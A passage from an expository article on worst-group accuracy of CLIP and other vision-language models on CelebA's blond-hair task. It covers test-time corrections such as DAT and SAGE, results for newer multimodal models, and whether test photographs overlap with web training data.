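With the strictest cut-off, blond men would again be the worst group, but the model would recognise 78% of them, compared with 37% for the standard networks. The middle row is close to group DRO's 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average. The real curves may have different shapes, and a researcher would need the model's probabilities and some labelled images to choose the cut-off. Still, the estimate suggests that the worst group changed largely because of the model's cut-off.

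Hosseini and colleagues argue that CelebA is no longer a challenge for vision-language models in zero-shot tests. That is reasonable if the only concern is misclassifying blond men. But 75% accuracy on the largest group, whatever its cause, would be a serious problem for someone who needs answers that match CelebA's labels.

### Corrections at test time

Several methods adjust a model's scores without changing its weights. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, start from the observation that CLIP's features are unevenly spread. A face can be similar to the description of a group while lying far from that group's actual photographs. Their method, DAT, lowers the score in such cases:

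1. Take 128 reference photographs from each of the four groups in CelebA's validation set, chosen so that their average features are close to the group's average.
2. Compute the similarity $s_g$ between the test photograph and a description of each group, such as "a photo of a male celebrity with blonde hair".
3. Find the test photograph's ten nearest neighbours among each group's references. Divide its distance to the tenth by the corresponding distance for each neighbour, and average the ratios. The result, $D_g$, is large if the photograph lies in a sparse region.
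4. Correct each similarity by dividing it by $D_g$.
5. For each hair class, also average the two corrected scores with the similarity to a description that mentions only hair. Choose the class with the highest corrected or averaged score.

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 to "blond woman" and 0.25 to "dark-haired woman", with $D_g$ values of 1.2 and 1.0. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.25, so "dark-haired woman" now scores higher.

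The table compares DAT with ordinary zero-shot classification for three versions of CLIP.

| CLIP version | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DAT | Average, ordinary | Average, DAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 80.79% | 81.58% | 87.09% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 78.53% | 84.27% | 87.09% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 84.94% | 81.20% | 86.54% |

DAT raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 points for two versions and slightly lowered it for the third. Even the corrected averages are about the same as the score for always answering "not blond".

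The worst group seems to differ between the rows. DAT's scores of 80.79% and 78.53% match 143 and 139 correct answers out of 177, so the worst group was probably blond men, with three of the usual 180 images missing. The ordinary ViT-B/32 score fits 142 out of 180, which would mean 38 blond men were misclassified, the same number as for DAT's 78.53%. The ViT-L/14 scores fit neither 177 nor 180 images, so the worst group there was probably one of the larger ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues name dark-haired men as CelebA's worst group in one of their analyses.

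DAT needs no training, but it does use 512 reference photographs from CelebA with hair and gender labels. These are much like the small balanced set on which DFR retrains the last layer. A variant called DAT\* infers gender from the photograph instead of using the label.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested the wording by averaging over several words for each gender, such as "man", "gentleman" and "boy". On CelebA, this changed DAT's worst-group accuracy by less than a point. DAT\* was more sensitive because it uses these words to sort its reference photographs, and its score with ResNet-50 rose from 78.53% to 81.92%. On Waterbirds, replacing "water" and "land" with the vaguer "fluid" and "ground" lowered DAT\*'s worst-group accuracy from 79.75% to 67.44%, while changing the rest of the sentence mattered less. The CelebA test varied only the words for gender, so it doesn't show the effect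 of using other words for hair colour, which probably affect the cut-off most.

*SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no labelled images and is unrelated to the SAGE that generates faces. For each photograph, it tries 80 sentence templates and keeps the one that gives the largest difference between the photograph's similarities to the two hair classes. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 80.4% for a randomly chosen template and 75.5% for all 80 combined. The model can strongly favour the wrong class, but on CelebA its predictions were more often right when the difference was large.

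Wording and other details of the test can affect the result as much as a correction does. For ordinary zero-shot classification with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Ye and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, the study of 194 models reports 75.8%, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 78.9%. A new method can therefore appear to gain or lose ten points depending on the baseline.

### Newer and larger multimodal models

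Results by group for newer models on the blond-hair task are hard to find. In the closest comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked several models whether people in CelebA had wavy hair. They divided the images only by gender, so "lower of the two" in the table is the accuracy for all men or all women, whichever is lower.

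| Model | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard network trained on CelebA | 86.57% | 83.76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.71% | 80.54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.04% | 72.18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.76% | 66.02% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.83% | 32.69% |

All four general models did worse than the standard network. On gender classification in UTKFace, the same four scored 97% and the standard network 93%. They can evidently interpret faces, so much of their difficulty with wavy hair may come from the label. A network trained on CelebA can learn how much wave the annotators required, while a zero-shot model has only the word "wavy". The same probably applies to "blond".

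These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well the best current systems perform. A more capable model might identify hair colour more accurately but still use a different threshold for blond than CelebA's labels do. Giving it a few labelled examples or a written definition of blond would test whether that difference explains the remaining errors.

### Possible exposure to the test photographs

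CelebA is split by person, but this prevents a model from recognizing the test celebrities only if it has never seen them elsewhere. Models trained on web data almost certainly have seen them. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) reports that it is very hard to find public figures who are missing from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, searched the larger LAION-5B collection for matches to 1,000 CelebA photographs. For 728 of them, the search returned at least three images that apparently showed the same person. They counted an image as a match if its features were about as close to those of the CelebA photograph as the features of other CelebA photographs of that person, so some matches may be lookalikes. Because they matched people rather than files, the result doesn't show that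 the CelebA files themselves were in the collection.

CLIP's features also contain enough information to identify many celebrities. When Bhat and Jain searched CelebA for the nearest match to each of its images, ViT-L/14 found another photograph of the same person 81% of the time. A model could therefore link a face to a name, and the name to text about a "blonde actress", without relying entirely on the hair in the picture. This would help with people who always have the same hair colour but cause errors with those who dye it.

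Developers can remove copies of test images from their training data. OpenAI built a near-duplicate detector to measure the overlap, and *DataComp* (2023) flagged about 2.8% of its downloaded samples as near-duplicates of evaluation images. Removal works only for the test sets that developers check, and it leaves other photographs of the same celebrities in place.

Exposure to CelebA's labels would be a more serious problem than exposure to its photographs. Qwen2-VL is unlikely to have memorised the hair labels extensively, because it contradicts almost a fifth of them. Familiarity with the faces is harder to rule out. Researchers could test for this by finding celebrities whose hair colour changes between photographs and checking whether a model makes more errors on the colour that is unusual for that person.
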